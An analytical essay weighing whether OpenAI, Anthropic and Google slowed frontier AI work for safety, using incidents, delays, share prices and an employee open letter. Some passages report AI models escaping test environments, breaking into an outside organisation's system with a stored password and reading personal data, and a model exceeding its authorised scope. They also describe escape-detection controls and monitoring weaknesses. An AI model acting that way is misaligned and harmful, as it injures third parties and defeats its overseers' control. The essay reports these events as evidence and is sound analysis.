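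Outsiders can check part of this account. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, whose maintainers have since published a record of it. The record supports OpenAI's claim that it did security work, but not the dates it gave. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, so for three weeks the public could not know that the pause was over. In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, which they reported. OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

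Anthropic had similar problems. It disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had got out of their test environments and into real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. One found a stored password, took control of another organisation's system and read someone's personal data. Anthropic then suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning.

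Both companies also built automatic controls. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's system alerts its safety and security staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, then triggers a pause if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic's system blocks anything that looks like an escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. These controls are useful, but a company would want them even if it cared only about avoiding lawsuits.

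OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra falls somewhere between a response to an incident and a precaution. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI acted before the model had harmed any customers. But a business would not want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions, especially from a company whose agents had recently attacked somebody. OpenAI may also have lost only one version rather than a whole generation, since the blogger thezvi already expected GPT-6.2 Astra in late October.

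These episodes reveal little about either company's values, but they count against the strongest form of the claim, since neither company waited for Google to stop first.

### Delays made in advance

Anthropic's withholding of Mythos was the longest of the delays and probably the largest sacrifice. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing in October that the company had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If the model was ready, keeping it off general sale for four months could also have meant a large loss of sales, because it was Anthropic's best model and the company earns most of its revenue from new ones. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter.

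Two things reduce the restriction's value as a signal. First, a disaster involving Mythos could have led to lawsuits and strict new laws, so an indifferent company might also have held the model back for a while. Second, a developer can use a model it doesn't sell. METR thought most of Anthropic's recent acceleration probably came from its own use of AI, mainly to assist its researchers, so the company could lose months of sales without losing as many months of research. The restriction also wasn't fully effective, since an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

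Google's restricted release of Gemini 4 Argon, which 9to5Google reported on 30 September, is much harder to interpret. Google may have worried about misuse or lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone. It may also have given officials time to examine the model. The Internet Governance Project (2026) describes a June executive order under which developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days with a highly capable model before releasing it to other trusted partners. Any of these reasons could have led an indifferent company to restrict the release too. Google was rolling out Gemini 4 models within about two weeks, so any delay to the whole series was short.

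Anthropic's postponement of pretraining is the most informative case because no single incident obviously forced it. Amodei disclosed the dates in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, he wrote that Anthropic had decided to require better security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend) than it had at the time, and that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents". But Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems earlier in the year, and those break-ins probably influenced the standard the company set.

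The stated reasons also differ slightly. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that it wanted to protect its model weights and intellectual property from theft, while Amodei mentioned the weights and alignment in the essay. Protecting the weights serves both safety and profit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) notes that a training run can take months and cost many millions of dollars, so any company would want to stop a thief from getting the result for nothing. Improving alignment is better evidence of concern about safety, though it also makes a model easier to sell.

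Other changes suggest the same thing. Starting in April, before either company's break-ins became public, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work. That is roughly 3% of the 5,300 people it employed by September. These engineers could otherwise have built products to sell, though the company also needed them to protect its own assets.

The 14-day wait sets research back much less. Even if a new model would have made research 50% faster, going without it for 14 days loses only a week of work. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and Anthropic decides which work counts. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei's essay doesn't mention anyone checking that the wait is observed or recording which projects used the model during it.

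Anthropic could easily fix this by letting its outside evaluators inspect such a record. In September, it committed to giving them access like an employee's, but thezvi thinks both Anthropic and OpenAI have given less access than that because they want to protect their intellectual property.

The hold on new general releases is hard to judge so early. It probably did Anthropic little harm in its first weeks, since the company had released two models on 9 November. The harm will grow if Google and OpenAI launch better models while the hold lasts.

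### Was the six-week delay real?

Tech Trenches makes the best case for doubting Anthropic's account of its delay. Outsiders never saw the original schedule and won't see pretraining begin, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. Its prospectus, filed on 26 October, listed a delay of "more than a month" as a business risk. Five weeks later, Amodei presented the delay to the public as an example of responsibility. Anthropic kept selling new products, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay.

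A reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested another possibility, that Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next few weeks on the later stages of their training anyway. The "delay" would then be an ordinary gap between two training runs.

Amodei rejects the charge that six weeks is trivial, arguing that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would be nearly half its lead. If METR is right that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled in a year, six weeks now brings about as much progress as twelve weeks did the year before.

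One can also estimate the most that Anthropic could lose in sales. Yeni Şafak gives its third-quarter revenue growth as 45%. If all growth depended on new models and continued at that rate, a six-week delay would leave revenue about 16% lower than without the delay. The true loss should be much smaller, because Anthropic can still improve and sell models it has already pretrained.

The risk of a lawsuit or a leak also makes it unlikely that Anthropic simply made up the delay. A false statement in the prospectus could expose the company to lawsuits, which is why even Tech Trenches believes that something moved. Many employees would know if the story were invented, and another of StanislavKrym's readers expected that one of them would then speak out.

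Neither risk shows how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. A company can truthfully tell investors that it postponed a training run without telling them that it would have used the time for something else anyway. This makes the suggestion of an ordinary gap the sceptics' hardest point to answer. The best evidence would be a plan from before the decision showing how many computers Anthropic had reserved for pretraining in November, along with a record of what it later did with them. Anthropic gave up little if it used them to improve models it was about to sell, and more if it gave them to safety researchers. An outside evaluator could confirm the dates and the use of the computers without revealing anything about the model.

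Tech Trenches also finds it suspicious that Anthropic's warnings so often come close to product launches and financial events, though it admits it can't prove anyone timed them. The timing is weak evidence of this. Between 1 September and 30 November, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, filed its prospectus, released two more models and listed its shares. Of the 91 days in that period, 66 were within ten days of at least one of these events, so a warning published on a random day would have had a 73% chance of looking well timed.

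### Why the share price settles little

Anthropic's shares rose $14.57 to close at $106.45 on 30 November, according to the Associated Press report published by WPXI. Some readers will conclude that the delay cost shareholders nothing, or even that Amodei announced it to please them.

The sceptics' own evidence makes this unlikely. Investors could read about the delay in the prospectus more than three weeks before the shares began trading, so the price should already have reflected it. The essay added the dates and the chance of an extension, neither of which is obviously good for profits.

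The size of the rise is another reason for doubt. The company was worth roughly $1.5 trillion at the offer price, so a rise of $14.57 a share added about $260 billion. That is more than three times Anthropic's annual revenue at October's rate, and it is hard to believe that six weeks of caution was worth so much.

Tech Trenches offers a more ordinary explanation for part of the rise. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes that many funds copy, was adding Anthropic at the close of trading that day, so those funds had to buy the shares. The shares were up only about 7% in the morning. Investors may also have liked Amodei's proposals for regulation, or been excited about a company that had listed eleven days earlier. To separate these causes, an analyst would have to compare Anthropic with similar companies over several announcements.

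Investors' reactions to calls for a slowdown also vary. Martin writes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that AI stocks fell after the executives' statements in September. Anthropic's executives had to decide before they knew how the price would move.

### What employees and executives said they wanted

In late July 2026, employees of frontier developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. According to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the employees called for the ability to slow frontier AI development, and the letter had 1,224 signatures. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

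*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces an incomplete list of the signatories, copied on 28 July, which includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The Anthropic signatories equal about a tenth of the company's workforce two months later. Many of these employees own shares, whose value could fall if their companies slowed down. But signing is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the shares, and because the signatories chose to sign, the list doesn't show what their colleagues think. Of the 1,134 people on the list, 267 signed anonymously, perhaps because they feared trouble at work or disliked publicity.

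Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, still gives talks to employees of AI companies. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that these employees keep asking themselves "Should we stop? Are we the good guys?" Employees who invite a well-known critic to speak are probably more worried than most, so his account shows that some people at these companies have doubts, but not how many.

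Executives expressed similar doubts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed that developers admit outside evaluators, that democratic governments and the industry coordinate the pace of AI, and that the United States seek agreements with China. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. Of these proposals, Anthropic committed itself only to admitting outside evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit them too, and said companies needn't wait for new laws before acting on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Martin reports that the leaders of Google and xAI also agreed with Amodei within a day.

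Martin compares the developers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by continuing, whether or not the other stops, but both would be better off if both stopped. Even a completely selfish player would welcome an agreement that held everyone back. An executive's call for the whole industry to slow down is therefore weak evidence that he puts safety before profit. The same is true of OpenAI's statement of 30 November, in which the company asked every frontier developer to promise never to build superintelligence if doing so meant losing control of it. According to Tech Trenches, the statement set no threshold or deadline and named nobody to enforce the promise.

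Individuals can send more convincing signals than these. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. People who resign give up their jobs, so resigning is better evidence of conviction than signing a letter. But it also removes a worried person from the company, and those who remain may be more willing to go fast. Members of a company can sincerely want a slowdown while the company does not slow down, as the theory of group agency predicts.

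### How much of the claim is true

AI developers sometimes slow down even when their rivals do not. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their work after break-ins, and Anthropic postponed pretraining while Google was releasing new models. If they had been in a strict prisoner's dilemma, in which any slowdown is a loss, neither would have stopped voluntarily. A developer's values or the dangers to the company can outweigh the loss, at least when the delay is short.

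A narrower claim fits the evidence much better: no developer will delay long enough to give up its lead unless its rivals slow down too. The Mythos delay comes closest to a counterexample, but by Amodei's account Anthropic gave up only part of its lead. By late October, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi thought the company clearly had the best model on the market again. The other delays lasted days or weeks, except for that of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI could replace with a later version.

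Anthropic's own statements also support the narrower claim. In June, it called for leading developers to pause or slow down together, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, admitting evaluators is the only step Anthropic will take alone to pace frontier development. In November, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he promised that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

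A company's refusal to give up its lead doesn't prove that it cares only about money. One of StanislavKrym's readers gives an example in which Anthropic thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it first and a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping while rivals continued would then look like a mistake even to people who cared only about safety. Critics can answer that every developer may think it is the careful one and has an obvious interest in thinking so.

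Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The narrower claim would also be false if Anthropic were still delaying in April 2027 while Google or OpenAI sold a clearly better model, and an outside evaluator confirmed that Anthropic could have started months earlier.
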